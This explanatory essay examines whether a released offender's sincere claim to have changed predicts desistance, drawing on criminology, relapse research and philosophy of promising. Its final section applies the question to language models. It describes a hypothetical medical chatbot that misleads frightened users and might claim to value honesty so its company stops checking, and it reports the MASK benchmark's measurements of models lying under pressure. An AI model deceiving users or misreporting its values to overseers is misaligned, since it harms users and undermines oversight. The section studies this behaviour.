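A prisoner may truly come to want a different life and still go back to crime, because his friends, debts and habits are the same as before. He also made his decision in prison, where he was fairly calm and had few chances to break it. Criminologists have described how much of an offender's daily life has to change along with his values. Psychologists have studied how good intentions fail from hour to hour, but mostly in smokers and drinkers. To see how these findings might apply, suppose Owen Rudd, the invented robber, really had stopped wanting to rob people.

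### Conventional values and criminal routines

Even persistent offenders often have fairly ordinary values. At the first interview, Bottoms and Shapland asked the young Sheffield offenders what kind of person they would like to become, and most answers were about going straight, being a family man or living a normal life. One man, whom they call John, was 20 and had nine convictions, a history of heroin and crack use, and no work experience. He said there was nothing good in his life, but he wanted to be confident, hardworking and trustworthy.

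Even so, most of these men were convicted of new offences over the next three years. A man who leaves prison saying that he now wants a normal life may really want one, and be wrong only in thinking that the wish is new. If he wanted the same thing before his last offence, wanting it did not keep him from offending.

Bottoms and Shapland think a persistent offender's conduct can fail to match his values because his daily routines have become tied to crime. He has to change where he lives, whom he sees and how he gets money, and each of these takes time. About 60 percent of the Sheffield men had not had a job of any kind in the year before the first interview. Three of the four obstacles to going straight that the men named most often were about money: having too little of it, seeing easy ways to get it, and having no work. The fourth was the excitement of crime. Men who named more obstacles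 went on to offend more, so they seem to have had some idea of what would make it hard to stop.

Concern for victims sometimes came later than the wish for a normal life. At first John said he regretted none of his crimes. By the fourth interview, when he was trying to stop, he felt sorry for the people he had burgled and robbed, so remorse probably wasn't what made him want to change.

### Four kinds of compliance

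Bottoms distinguishes four kinds of *compliance*, or ways in which people come to obey the law:

- *Instrumental* compliance comes from self-interest. Rudd stays out of shops at night because he fears another sentence.
- *Normative* compliance comes from accepting society's norms, or from attachment to people who accept them. Rudd thinks robbery is wrong, or can't bear to let his daughter down.
- *Situational* compliance comes from the surroundings. Rudd doesn't rob shops in prison because there are none to rob.
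- *Habitual* compliance comes from long practice. Rudd has lived within the law for so long that robbery no longer occurs to him.

A change of values mainly strengthens normative compliance. In prison, Rudd also had a great deal of situational compliance, which he lost the day he was released, and five months at a warehouse gave him little time to form habits. After he lost the job, little besides his new values and his fear of prison kept him compliant.

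The Sheffield men who did better had several kinds of compliance at once. Kevin, a heavy drinker, served four short sentences during the study, mostly for assault. When the researchers found him again, 22 months after the third interview, he said he had stopped offending four months earlier, apart from using cannabis. He cared about his new girlfriend and her young daughter, a form of normative compliance. His girlfriend drank little, so he was seldom in the pub, and he did not want to go to prison and lose her. He also had a job with his stepfather.

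Most of the things that made Kevin's reform look solid depended on his relationship with his girlfriend. If she had left, he could have lost his reason to stay sober, his evenings away from the pub and much of his fear of prison, all in the same week, even if he still believed everything he had told the interviewer.

Len, who had no girlfriend, wanted to stop offending because he was sick of being homeless, and he made some progress while living in a hostel near the city centre. Then he was convicted of taking a car and driving it while over the alcohol limit, which shocked him. He moved back to his mother's house on the edge of the city, avoided his old friends and usually stayed in seven nights a week. By the last interview he said he had given up drink, drugs and crime. Bottoms and Shapland call changes like moving away and avoiding old friends *diachronic self-control*, which means arranging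 one's life in advance so that temptations don't arise. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* cites some recent research suggesting that self-control works best at this early stage, before a temptation arises.

Zed, who had eight convictions, nearly all for assault or criminal damage, had made a "definite decision to stop" because he was wasting his life in custody. He committed another serious assault soon after the second interview. After his next release, he had been in a hostel for three days when some other residents wanted heroin, and he arranged to supply it. He later planned to marry and settle down, but was soon serving three years for robbery and possessing heroin. He said that every time he got out he promised to change, and it didn't happen.

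Bottoms and Shapland see this remark as an example of the passivity that Maruna found among active offenders in Liverpool. But Kevin had said almost the same thing at his third interview, less than two years before he reported that he had stopped. The men differed more clearly in how they lived. Len moved away from the people he used to get into trouble with, while Zed lived in a hostel among people who wanted heroin, and he had no plan for refusing them.

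### Wanting a house and family, and stealing to pay for them

A man can also keep his new goals but return to crime as a way to reach them. Doekhie and Van Ginneken followed 23 Dutch men from prison until a year after release. Fourteen reported no crime at either interview after release, and nine reported some. In both groups, all but one man hoped for a settled home and family life.

Six of the men thought crime was the best way to support a family. Roy said that a man had to provide for his wife and children and couldn't live off her money. Wessel expected to earn at most 1,300 euros a month from a job and thought a girlfriend might add 1,600, but he wanted at least 6,000 more. Ab grew cannabis and took pride in his harvest. After his daughter was born, he considered moving to another city so that people wouldn't talk about him in front of her, but he didn't consider giving up the business.

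When men like these talk about family life, a board should ask how they plan to pay for it. Vince, who did stop offending, used to buy a whole new outfit when he went into town. A year after his release, he bought only shoes and said he had accepted that crime could get him things an ordinary job could not.

Other men gave up crime as a means but did not know what to do instead. Tom is probably the Dutch study's best example of a sincere attempt that failed. He had a wife, two children and a long criminal record, and before his release he had high hopes of a normal life. He tried to live one for the first few months and loved a brief job as a cook. But he went back to drugs and to his criminal friends, and his marriage suffered. A year after release he was homeless and committing crimes again. He still wanted to change, but said he knew life on the streets and didn't know how people with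 normal lives coped with setbacks.

### Deciding while calm

Tom's plans may have seemed easier in prison because people in a calm, or "cold", state underestimate how strongly hunger, pain, craving or fear will affect them in a "hot" one. The economist George Loewenstein called this the *hot/cold empathy gap*. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) gives Loewenstein's explanation that people remember the facts about such states better than the feelings. A man can remember that he once craved a drink more than ever before, but he can't bring the craving back to test his plans against it.

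Nordgren describes a survey that asked high-school smokers whether they would still be smoking in five years. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent expected to be, but 43 percent still smoked five years later. For pack-a-day smokers, the figures were 30 percent and more than 70 percent. The gap between calm and craving may explain these errors, but the teenagers may also have known little about addiction.

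In a study of childbirth, most of the women who had planned to do without anaesthesia changed their minds once labour began. Women who had given birth before were just as likely to do so, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. If a prisoner's mind works the same way, having relapsed before won't necessarily teach him how temptation will feel next time. Rudd had already failed twice to stay sober, and he could have remembered both failures accurately and still underestimated the third temptation.

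This mistake differs from Polivy and Herman's false hope syndrome, in which making a resolution feels good and people expect too much from it. Rudd could expect a hard year and still misjudge how he would think on its worst evening. But most of the evidence concerns bodily urges. When Nordgren wrote, he knew of only one published study that had found the gap for an emotion. In that study, students agreed to perform an embarrassing mime a week later, and many backed out. The theory fits craving for alcohol well, but it is less certain to apply to the wish for quick money.

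### Too much trust in one's own self-control

A person who underestimates temptation will also see less need to avoid it. In one of Nordgren's experiments, men considered joining a study, in fact fictitious, that would pay 500 euros for three weeks of sexual abstinence. They could set themselves a penalty of up to 30 euros for failing, to help them abstain. Men who had just watched an erotic film chose an average penalty of 7.63 euros, compared with 5.37 for men who had watched a fashion show. The calmer men saw less need to commit themselves in this way, and a prisoner might likewise see less need for a tag that detects alcohol if a parole board offered him one.

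Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009), in *The restraint bias*, tested whether such confidence leads people into temptation. According to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*, they gave 53 smokers a sham test of impulse control and told them at random that their impulse control was high or low. The smokers could then win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. The prize was larger the closer they kept a cigarette: in another room, on the desk, in the hand or in the mouth. Smokers who believed they had strong self-control typically held the cigarette, while the others left it on the desk. The confident group were three times as likely to smoke it.

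The researchers assigned the flattering result at random, so the belief itself must have made the difference, unless the groups happened to differ at the start. They also followed 55 people from a programme for giving up smoking, all of whom had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette (Jarrett, 2009, *Step away from the cookie jar!*). Those who rated their impulse control more highly tried less hard to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers, and more of them had relapsed four months later.

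That was a small group, and much of the other research on smoking suggests the opposite. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (Hendershot, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2011) describes a review of 54 studies in which more confident smokers were somewhat less likely to relapse. The link was weak when researchers measured confidence before the attempt to quit and stronger when they measured it after the quitting day. Even then, confidence explained only about 2 percent of the variation in outcomes. A prisoner who reports confidence before his release is like a smoker who has not yet reached the quitting day.

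The findings are compatible if confidence helps people resist a temptation once they face it but also makes them less careful to avoid it. In that case, asking Rudd how sure he is would be less useful than asking which pubs, streets and people he plans to avoid. The board should worry if he is confident that he doesn't need to avoid any.

Avoidance can become exhausting, though. *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort* (Addiction, 2025) reports on almost 2,000 people, most of whom had given up smoking years earlier. Over two years, 9.2 percent started again. Being tired of the effort predicted relapse better than either strong urges or low confidence. The odds of relapse were 1.64 times as high for people with high fatigue as for those with low fatigue, so if 8 percent of the low-fatigue group had relapsed, about 12.5 percent of the high-fatigue group would have. Staying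 home seven nights a week was a sensible precaution for Len, but it is hard to imagine a man in his early twenties keeping that up for years.

### How one lapse becomes a relapse

Rudd started drinking after the warehouse and before the robbery. In 1985, the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon proposed a model of this kind of sequence in addiction. They distinguished a *lapse*, a first return to the old behaviour, from a *relapse*, in which the person gives up the attempt to change.

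In Marlatt and Gordon's account, a person who has quit drinking enters a risky situation, such as an evening alone after bad news. If he has some way of coping, he gets through it and becomes more confident. Otherwise he may have a drink, and what happens next depends partly on how he explains it to himself. Someone who thinks "I had a terrible day and went to the wrong place" can go home and try again. Someone who takes the drink as proof of personal failure feels guilty and may stop trying. Marlatt and Gordon called this reaction the *abstinence violation effect*, and thought it more likely in people who see change as all or nothing.

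Parts of this sequence have good support. In one study that Hendershot and colleagues describe, smokers used a coping response in 91 percent of the temptations they resisted, but in only 24 percent of those that ended in a lapse. In another, social drinkers who were more upset about breaking their own limits went on to drink more. Smokers whose confidence was lower in the days after a lapse were more likely to return to smoking altogether. Marlatt was one of the review's four authors, but the review also reports less favorable results, including scant evidence that teaching people coping skills improves their coping.

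A lapse can also develop within hours. In one study, smokers' lapses were unrelated to their mood on the preceding days, but their mood had been getting worse in the hours just before. If offenders are similar, a probation officer who saw Rudd on Monday could truthfully report that he was doing well, and Rudd could still be drunk by Thursday night.

A sincere belief in total reform might make the abstinence violation effect worse. If Rudd has told everyone that the robber "wasn't the real me", he can't easily explain a night when he behaves like his old self. He may decide that he never changed and has nothing left to protect. A man who had claimed only to be getting better at avoiding trouble could treat the same night as a setback, as Len did after he took the car. This is speculation, since the studies of smokers and drinkers did not compare people by the stories they told about themselves.

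The model also fits drinking better than robbery. A counsellor can reasonably tell a client that one drink is a chance to learn something, but not that a first robbery is, because the victim has already suffered. For Rudd, the time to apply the model is between taking the first drink and reaching the shop.

### Restraint learned in the wrong place

Some of what a prisoner learns in prison may not carry over to life outside. The psychologist Mark Bouton has studied this problem mainly in rats. In a typical experiment, a rat learns in one box that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then moves it to a second box, with a different smell and floor, where pressing brings nothing, and the rat gradually stops. Back in the first box, it starts pressing again, although the lever still brings no food. Bouton calls this *renewal*. He concludes that the rat keeps both lessons, and that its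 surroundings help determine which one it acts on.

Renewal can also happen in a third box the rat has never seen, though often less strongly. The first lesson seems to carry over to new places more easily than the second. If people are similar, moving Rudd to an unfamiliar town would help him avoid his old friends but would not guarantee that he kept the restraint he learned in prison.

Rudd may be worse off than the rat. The rat pressed the lever and got nothing, but prison gave Rudd little opportunity to learn restraint around pubs or shops. He could have learned other things there, such as walking away from an insult, but he would have learned them on a prison wing, sober and with officers nearby, and might not manage them in a bar.

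Hendershot and colleagues note that current theories of learning treat recently changed behaviour as unstable and easily swayed by its setting. The human relapse figures are at least consistent with this, although prisoners, unlike rats, can plan, remember advice and telephone someone. One obvious remedy is for prisoners to practise restraint outside prison, on temporary release or under supervision. Animal experiments give mixed support to the idea that restraint lasts better when it is learned in several places.

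Supervision also continues some of prison's restrictions. Doekhie's thesis, *Dimensions of desistance* (2019), reports that close monitoring helped some of the men who had been unsure about giving up crime. Some withdrew from social life because they didn't trust themselves to resist temptation. But strict conditions and an ankle bracelet made it harder to meet new people, and those men might have needed new friends by the time supervision ended.

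### Was the value ever there?

A sceptic can fairly object that if Rudd had really cared about shop workers, he would not have threatened one nine months later. If no amount of bad conduct could count against a man's claim to have good values, a board could learn nothing from the claim.

But the sceptic's rule implies that nearly everyone who tries to give up smoking unassisted never really wanted to stop, which is hard to believe. Yong, Borland and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse*, put the failure rate of such attempts at 95 percent. Many of these people eventually succeed after several failures, and the sceptic would have to say that they really wanted to stop only on the last attempt. *The Addict in Us all* explains some failures more plausibly, as cases where a person has the right goal but an old habit keeps leading him into tempting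 situations.

Bottoms and Shapland take a middle position, using the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's idea of *reflective values*, which are the values a person endorses after considering everything that matters to him. He can really hold these values and still act on other wants, such as excitement or money to spend. Bottoms and Shapland say that Zed's wish to stop offending was clearly not strongly held. But the main evidence that it was weak is that he kept offending, so its weakness can't also explain why he did. Zed's view that people shouldn't get arrested for fighting is a little separate evidence that the wish was weak.

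Two philosophers give more exact accounts of what might be missing. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and think in ways that fit it. Saying it sincerely is only one part of the pattern. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing, and there may be no yes-or-no answer. If values work the same way, Rudd's sincere words at the hearing were part of caring about shopkeepers, but perhaps only a small part.

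Richard Holton defines a *resolution* as an intention that a person forms partly in order to stand firm against temptations he expects later. Weakness of will, for Holton, is giving up a resolution too readily. A weak-willed person may be acting on his judgement at the time, because temptation often changes that judgement. After a few drinks, Rudd may honestly think that one more robbery is justified, but he is still weak-willed if he gives up a resolution he made to resist that kind of temptation. On this account, he could have had the right values all along and failed to keep a decision that served them.

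The two views overlap. Schwitzgebel can allow that drink or panic sometimes blocks a disposition without removing it, just as thick packaging keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The views lead to different verdicts on Rudd only if we know how he behaved when nothing was tempting him. If his new value was only half-formed, some of his reactions should have been wrong even then. He might have laughed along with another prisoner's story about a terrified cashier, or felt nothing when he read about a robbery in the newspaper. If his reactions were right in all such cases, and he failed only when he was drunk and out of money, a broken resolution is the better explanation.

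Another test is to strengthen people's self-control without changing their values and see whether they do better. Hendershot and colleagues describe an experiment in which smokers practised small daily acts of self-control for two weeks before trying to quit. In the following month, they went longer without smoking than a control group. The practice presumably did not change what they thought of smoking, so the result favours Holton's explanation, at least for these smokers. It needs some caution, because related findings about willpower have often failed to replicate.

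A similar trial with released prisoners could first record how each man reacts to stories about victims, then give half of the men help planning for specific temptations. If broken resolutions are the main problem, the help should work best for the men whose reactions were already right. Men like Ab, who see nothing wrong with what they do, would benefit little from it.

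## Can believing that one has changed help to make it true?

A prisoner who believes he has changed may try harder because of it, so a claim that was doubtful when he made it could become true later. Several studies have found that people who are hopeful, or who see themselves differently, stay out of trouble for longer. But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, and people with better prospects have more reason to be hopeful. Some philosophers defend the unproven claim on other grounds, arguing that "I will not reoffend" can be a commitment, which a person can reasonably make without strong evidence that he will keep it.

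### The useful illusion

If Owen Rudd, the invented robber, had believed the reconviction figures for men like him, he might have seen little point in applying for a fourth job after three refusals. In *Does the experience of imprisonment affect optimism about reentry?*, Cid, Pedrosa and colleagues quote Maruna's remark that people who have stopped offending have a perhaps useful "illusion" of "personal control over their own destiny". To explain how it could be useful, they cite research indicating that people who feel in control look for another way after a failure, and that people who don't much mind going back to prison try less hard to stay out.

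Suppose Rudd has a 30 percent chance of staying out of crime if he expects to fail, and a 45 percent chance if he is certain he will succeed. His certainty is a bad forecast, since he will probably fail anyway. But it raises his chance by 15 percentage points, which benefits him and the people he might otherwise rob, so talking him out of it would do harm. A parole board could leave his confidence alone and still estimate his chance at 45 percent.

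These numbers are invented, and confidence doesn't always help. In the restraint-bias experiment, the more confident smokers took bigger risks and gave in more often. Maruna's illusion would help Rudd only if it made him more persistent without making him less careful.

### Fear first, then a new self

Raymond Paternoster and Shawn Bushway proposed a fuller account in 2009, the identity theory of desistance. In *Desistance from Crime and Identity*, Paternoster, Bachman and colleagues (2016) explain that a person keeps seeing himself as an offender as long as crime seems worthwhile. When a victim fights back, or his girlfriend leaves him while he is in prison, he blames bad luck or a useless accomplice and treats each failure as a separate event. After enough failures, he starts to connect them and decides that they are his own fault and that more will follow.

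He now has a *feared self*, a picture of the person he fears becoming. Fear gets him started, but to keep going he also needs a *possible self*, a picture of someone he would like to be. As his possible self develops, he loses some of his taste for quick money and parties, and other people notice. An employer or a law-abiding partner is more likely to take a chance on a man who seems to be changing.

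Sampson and Laub think that the job or marriage usually comes first, and that a man can stop offending without seeing himself differently. Paternoster and Bushway doubt that many good employers or partners would take on a man who had not begun to change, or that he would listen to them if they did. They think a steady job and a good relationship help but are not essential, since a man whose identity has changed can support himself through casual labour, or even by selling his blood.

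The theory supports claims like Rudd's less than it might seem to. It holds that people start to change when they believe that their troubles are their own doing and will continue. The possible self is someone they are still trying to become. Rudd told the board that he was *already* a different man, and someone who believes that may stop working to change.

### Which comes first?

LeBel, Burnett and colleagues (2008), in *Chicken and Egg of Subjective and Social Factors in Desistance From Crime*, looked at the order of events using the Oxford study of 130 repeat offenders, most of whom went back to crime. The men had described their hopes, expectations and likely obstacles before release, and their circumstances after it. Ten years later, the researchers traced 126 of them through criminal records. A man's state of mind before release helped to predict whether he would reoffend. Men did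 worse if they blamed society, their parents or a lack of lucky breaks, and saw failure as their destiny.

LeBel and colleagues concluded that state of mind affected reoffending both directly and indirectly, through the social circumstances men experienced after release. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 60 percent of hopeful men find steady work, compared with 30 percent of hopeless men. Among men with work, 50 percent of the hopeful and 60 percent of the hopeless reoffend. Among men without it, the rates are 80 and 90 percent.

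| | With work | Without work | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful men who reoffend** | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| **Hopeless men who reoffend** | 60% | 90% | 81% |

The reoffending rate is 19 percentage points lower among hopeful men than among men without hope. Ten of those points are direct, since that difference remains when both groups are in the same work situation. The other nine come indirectly through work, which lowers reoffending by 30 points and is 30 points more common among hopeful men (0.3 × 30 = 9).

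Paternoster and colleagues describe the Oxford result a little differently, saying that the men's subjective state, which included seeing oneself as a family man, was linked to reoffending only indirectly, through fewer problems after release. Either way, the model shows how hope could lead to success, but a man whose stepfather has promised him a job will also be more hopeful before release and more likely to be working afterwards, even if his hope has no effect.

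### Former addicts in Delaware

Paternoster and colleagues tested the identity theory on 1,044 people with drug problems who left prison in Delaware in the 1990s. Interviewers had asked them whether they considered themselves addicts, about nine months before release and again about six months after. Fifty-three percent said yes both times. Another 29 percent, whom the researchers called "reformed addicts", said yes the first time and no the second. Twelve percent said no both times, and 6 percent changed from no to yes.

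The researchers then counted the days from each person's release to the first arrest for a new crime, using records that ran to 2008. Half of the sample were arrested again within 408 days, 80 percent within three years, and 95 percent by the end of the records.

The reformed addicts typically took about 39 percent longer to be arrested than the people who called themselves addicts both times, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier arrests, drug use since release, work, relationships and several other factors. The 39 percent comes from a difference of 0.326 on a logarithmic scale of time, since *e* to the power 0.326 is about 1.39.

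Five extra months without an arrest are worth having, but few of these people avoided arrest altogether. Only about 50 people in the whole sample did, so even if all of them were among the roughly 300 who counted as reformed addicts, more than four in five of that group were arrested again. The researchers also tried a model in which some people give up crime completely on the day they leave prison. It fitted slightly better than the simpler model, but they kept the simpler one because so few people had avoided arrest.

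It is also unclear what the question about addiction measured. Someone can stop calling himself an addict and still see himself as a thief. He may also be in denial, as one of the article's reviewers pointed out. Paternoster and colleagues reply that the reformed addicts were the most likely to seek help for their drug use, which people in denial would probably not do. That is reasonable, though some of them may have sought help because a parole officer expected it.

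The results for the smallest group do not fit the theory well. By the same calculation, people who had *started* calling themselves addicts were arrested about 25 percent later than the persistent addicts. The group had only about 60 people, so this could easily be chance. But a change of answer in either direction could also be a good sign, perhaps because it means that someone has been thinking about the problem.

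The timing is also a problem. The researchers counted arrests from release, and the earliest came after two days, but the second interview took place six months after release. Anyone arrested before that interview already knew that things were going badly when he answered. A new arrest could have persuaded some people that they were still addicts, rather than the belief leading to the arrest.

The original project randomly assigned places in three drug treatment programmes, none of which significantly delayed arrest. It could not randomly assign people to stop seeing themselves as addicts, so the identity result is much weaker evidence of a cause.

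### Stories about the last drink

In 2013 the psychologists William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy reported a study of recovering alcoholics that collected their stories before measuring whether they stayed sober. They asked people who had recently become sober to describe their last drink. Some described it as the start of a positive change in themselves, much like Maruna's redemption script. At follow-up, these people were more likely to be sober than those who had told other kinds of story.

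Nearly all the released lifers in Massachusetts told a story of change, so those who succeeded could not be distinguished from those who failed by whether they told one. This comparison was possible among the drinkers because some of them told no such story. The drinkers also had no parole board to satisfy. Robert West has reported a similar result for smokers. Those who called themselves ex-smokers a week after quitting were more likely to be abstinent six months later.

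The findings about the drinkers and the Delaware prisoners are not fully consistent. Alcoholics Anonymous encourages members to keep calling themselves alcoholics however long they have been sober. A member who did so could tell a good story of personal change, but the Delaware researchers would have counted him as a persistent addict. How people think their lives are going seems to matter more than which label they accept.

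The story still may not have caused the sobriety. Someone whose first weeks without a drink went smoothly can more easily see the last drink as a turning point, and may also find the next few months easier. Redemptive stories also aren't always associated with doing well. McCoy and Dunlop (2017) found that among adult children of alcoholics, those who told more of these stories had worse emotional functioning.

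### Are the hopeful just better placed?

Cid and colleagues surveyed 538 people in Catalonia who were, on average, about four months from the end of a prison sentence. Those with more family support were more optimistic about life after release, and those who had experienced harsher prison conditions were less optimistic. The researchers see this as a reason for prisons to encourage family contact. But a supportive family can also provide a place to stay and help someone find a job, so it might increase both hope and success even if hope itself has no effect on success.

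Researchers can adjust for the advantages they have measured, but a prisoner knows about others. He may have just heard, for example, that his brother has a spare room. So a hopeful prisoner may do better simply because he was right about his chances.

Researchers have to change people's hope to find out what hope itself does. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has come closest to this by separating *expectations*, judgements about how likely something is, from *fantasies*, pleasant daydreams about it. She and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women in a weight-loss programme for a year. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but among women with similar expectations, those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost less. Oettingen also found that German graduates who often daydreamed about getting a good job sent out fewer applications and were earning less two years later.

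Those studies only observed people, but Heather Kappes and Oettingen later ran experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine an ideal future. They had less energy afterwards than people who imagined something less perfect. Oettingen argues that a vivid fantasy lets people enjoy success before they have done the work. Polivy and Herman made a similar point about resolutions. Oettingen recommends imagining the wish and then the main obstacle to it, which makes people try harder when they have a good chance of succeeding.

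This may explain why general optimism predicted nothing among the high-risk men in New Zealand, while having a plan to go straight did predict reconviction. Spending his evenings picturing Sunday lunch with his daughter could make Rudd feel reformed without making him any readier to cope with losing his job. He would do better to picture losing his job as well. But none of Oettingen's evidence comes from prisoners, and in her studies too the people who *expected* to succeed generally did better.

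### A decision instead of a forecast

So far, we have treated Rudd's claim as a belief that may or may not match the facts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If the man picks up margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. "I will not reoffend" can be a prediction, like the detective's list, or an intention, like the shopper's. If Rudd robs a shop, a psychologist who predicted that he wouldn't has misjudged him, whereas Rudd has failed to do what he said he would.

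Richard Moran develops this distinction between finding out what one will do and deciding it. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and now finds himself near the tables. The gambler can look at his resolution as a fact about himself and wonder whether it is strong enough, as a friend might. But the resolution holds only if he continues to stand by it, and he can't substitute evidence about himself for that commitment. Moran thinks the gambler can evade this commitment in two ways. He can use his record as an excuse, as if being a gambler settled what he will do, or he can announce that he is free and pretend that he has no record. A prisoner who says that the robber "wasn't the real me" comes close to the second.

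Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what someone should believe when he decides to do something that people usually fail to do. Suppose you decide to give up smoking and know that most people need several attempts. Three principles, each plausible, now conflict:

- If your evidence makes it likely that something is false, you should not believe it.
- A decision is serious only if you believe that you will carry it out.
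- A promise is sincere only if you believe that you will keep it.

To believe that you will never smoke again, you have to ignore the evidence that you will probably fail. But if you say "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", you don't sound as if you have really decided.

Marušić gives up the first principle for actions that are up to us. He defines an action as up to you if you could fail only by ceasing to try. Staying off cigarettes qualifies, but getting into Yale Law School does not, because you could do your best and still lose to better applicants. When an action is up to you, you may settle whether you will do it by asking whether it is worth doing. Your doctor, who has the same evidence but can't decide for you, should expect you to fail.

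Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that making a promise we have a significant chance of breaking needn't be irresponsible if keeping it is up to us. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that our evidence supports us more often than Marušić thinks, even where many others have failed. That argument would help a prisoner who has already changed his friends and habits more than it would help Rudd, who had himself failed twice to stay sober.

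*Promising to Try* (2015) sets out Marušić's objection to an obvious compromise, which is to promise only to try. If trying means resisting temptation, promising to try is as risky as the original promise. If it doesn't, the promise commits you to very little. But Rudd could promise something in between, such as ringing his probation officer on the day he loses a job. He is more likely to manage that than a lifetime of restraint, and it would still be of some use to the board.

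Marušić would probably object to making such plans central to the commitment. In *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015), he accepts that people should avoid temptation, but says that taking failure seriously does not mean planning for it. That may be good advice for someone getting married, but it is risky for someone giving up drink, because what he does after the first glass can determine whether he has a second, and by then he will be in a poor state to work out what to do.

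His argument also covers only part of what Rudd told the board. Rudd can promise not to rob anyone again, because that is up to him. But his claims that he now cares about shopkeepers and has become a different sort of man describe what he is already like. He can't make them true by deciding to, so he still needs evidence for them.

### One sentence, two listeners

Suppose 100 men with much the same history as Rudd told their parole boards they would never rob anyone again. All of them meant it, but 40 committed another robbery within two years.

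Rudd tells his daughter, "I will never rob anyone again." As a promise, this is the right thing to say, because he has excellent reasons to keep it and keeping it is up to him. If he had told her there was a 60 percent chance he would go the next two years without robbing anyone, she could fairly have asked what he meant to do about the 40 percent chance that he would.

He then says the same sentence to the board, which hears it as a prediction. It is a poor prediction because it treats as certain something that only 60 of the 100 men achieved for even two years. His sincerity is no reason for the board to raise its estimate above 60 percent, since the other men were sincere too. The board could raise it if he did something most of them had not, such as moving away from his old friends, provided that men who did this had robbed less.

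The mother of Rudd's daughter may need both his promise and the prediction. The promise might be enough for her to let the girl keep writing to him. If she is deciding whether the girl can spend weekends at his flat, she also needs to know how such promises usually turn out. Marušić thinks that someone who trusts a promiser may believe what the promiser believes, even against the evidence, and she might choose to trust Rudd in this way. But the woman behind the counter at the corner shop has not chosen to trust him, and she would be harmed if trusting him proved to be a mistake. The board is deciding partly on her behalf, so it should use the prediction.

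Rudd can accept this without taking anything back. He could tell the board that he is not going to rob anyone, but that it can't see how firmly he has decided, so he will wear a tag that detects alcohol. He can give the board this reason to doubt him without treating it as a reason to doubt himself.

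## Where does a language model's report about its own values come from?

A language model might write "I value honesty" because it has learned how AI assistants usually describe themselves, or because its developer trained it on documents about its own character. It might be playing the character of an honest assistant, which its training brought out. Or it might have some access to its own internal states, though the evidence for this explanation is the most limited. Each of these could lead to a false report without any attempt to deceive.

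Suppose a company's medical chatbot has been telling people that worrying symptoms are harmless, so the company fine-tunes it on several thousand frank answers. When the company then asks the chatbot what it cares about, it answers, "I value honesty." But it still plays down symptoms when a user sounds frightened, because none of the new examples involved a frightened user. Its report is at best partly true, much like the one Owen Rudd, the invented robber, gave his parole board.

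### What "sincere" could mean for a model

Rudd believed what he told the board. It is unclear whether a model can believe anything in that way, but we can define sincerity without referring to consciousness. A model's report is sincere if it matches what the model internally represents as true and the model does not produce it to mislead.

A model represents something as true, in this sense, if it holds information that shapes its answers to many different questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France. Such a model will name Paris in a quiz and also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital.

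Judging whether a model produced a report in order to mislead is harder, because that depends on why it wrote the report. The medical chatbot would count as lying if it internally represented that it misleads frightened users, and wrote "I value honesty" so that the company would stop checking. If it represented itself as honest with everyone, the same report would be a sincere error.

A model may also have no settled information about its values and just write a plausible sentence. That report would be neither sincere nor a lie, because the model would have nothing for the report to match or contradict.

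### Separating lies from mistakes

Many tests of whether models are honest really measure whether they know the right answer. Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate the two. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that anyone can check, such as whether more than 5 percent of Americans were poor in 2020. (The true figure was 11.4 percent.)

For each fact, one prompt pressures the model to state something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. In separate prompts, the researchers ask a neutral question about the fact three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two questions about related details. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

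Suppose a model says the poverty rate is above 5 percent when asked neutrally, but below 5 percent in a press statement. MASK counts that as a lie. If the model gives the lower figure every time, it is wrong but not lying. If its neutral answers contradict each other, it has no belief about the rate, so it cannot have lied.

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched MASK's classification 84 percent of the time, which is some evidence that the test detected more than confusion.

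MASK doesn't test why a model stated something false. Ren and colleagues wrote situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and inferred the model's intent from the situation. A model that treated the press statement as acting would still count as lying.

The method also works much less well for values. MASK covers only verifiable facts, and nobody has a verified list of a model's values to check its answers against. "What do you care about?" is already a neutral question, so the medical chatbot's answer would count as its belief, and there would be no separate statement to compare with it. The company could add pressure, for example by telling the chatbot that honesty is bad for business. If it still wrote "I value honesty", the company would know that the answer was stable. The answer could still be false, because a model that misled people in the same way under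 every kind of questioning would also pass.

### Describing a typical assistant

Some of the text that models learn from is about AI assistants, so a model can describe how assistants behave without knowing anything specific about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' self-descriptions contain more than this general knowledge. They gave twelve models nine kinds of test, including one that measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict its own results. They then asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

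When the models could see the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well, at 0.28. If the models had been drawing on private knowledge of themselves, their answers about AI agents in general should have been worse predictors. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35.

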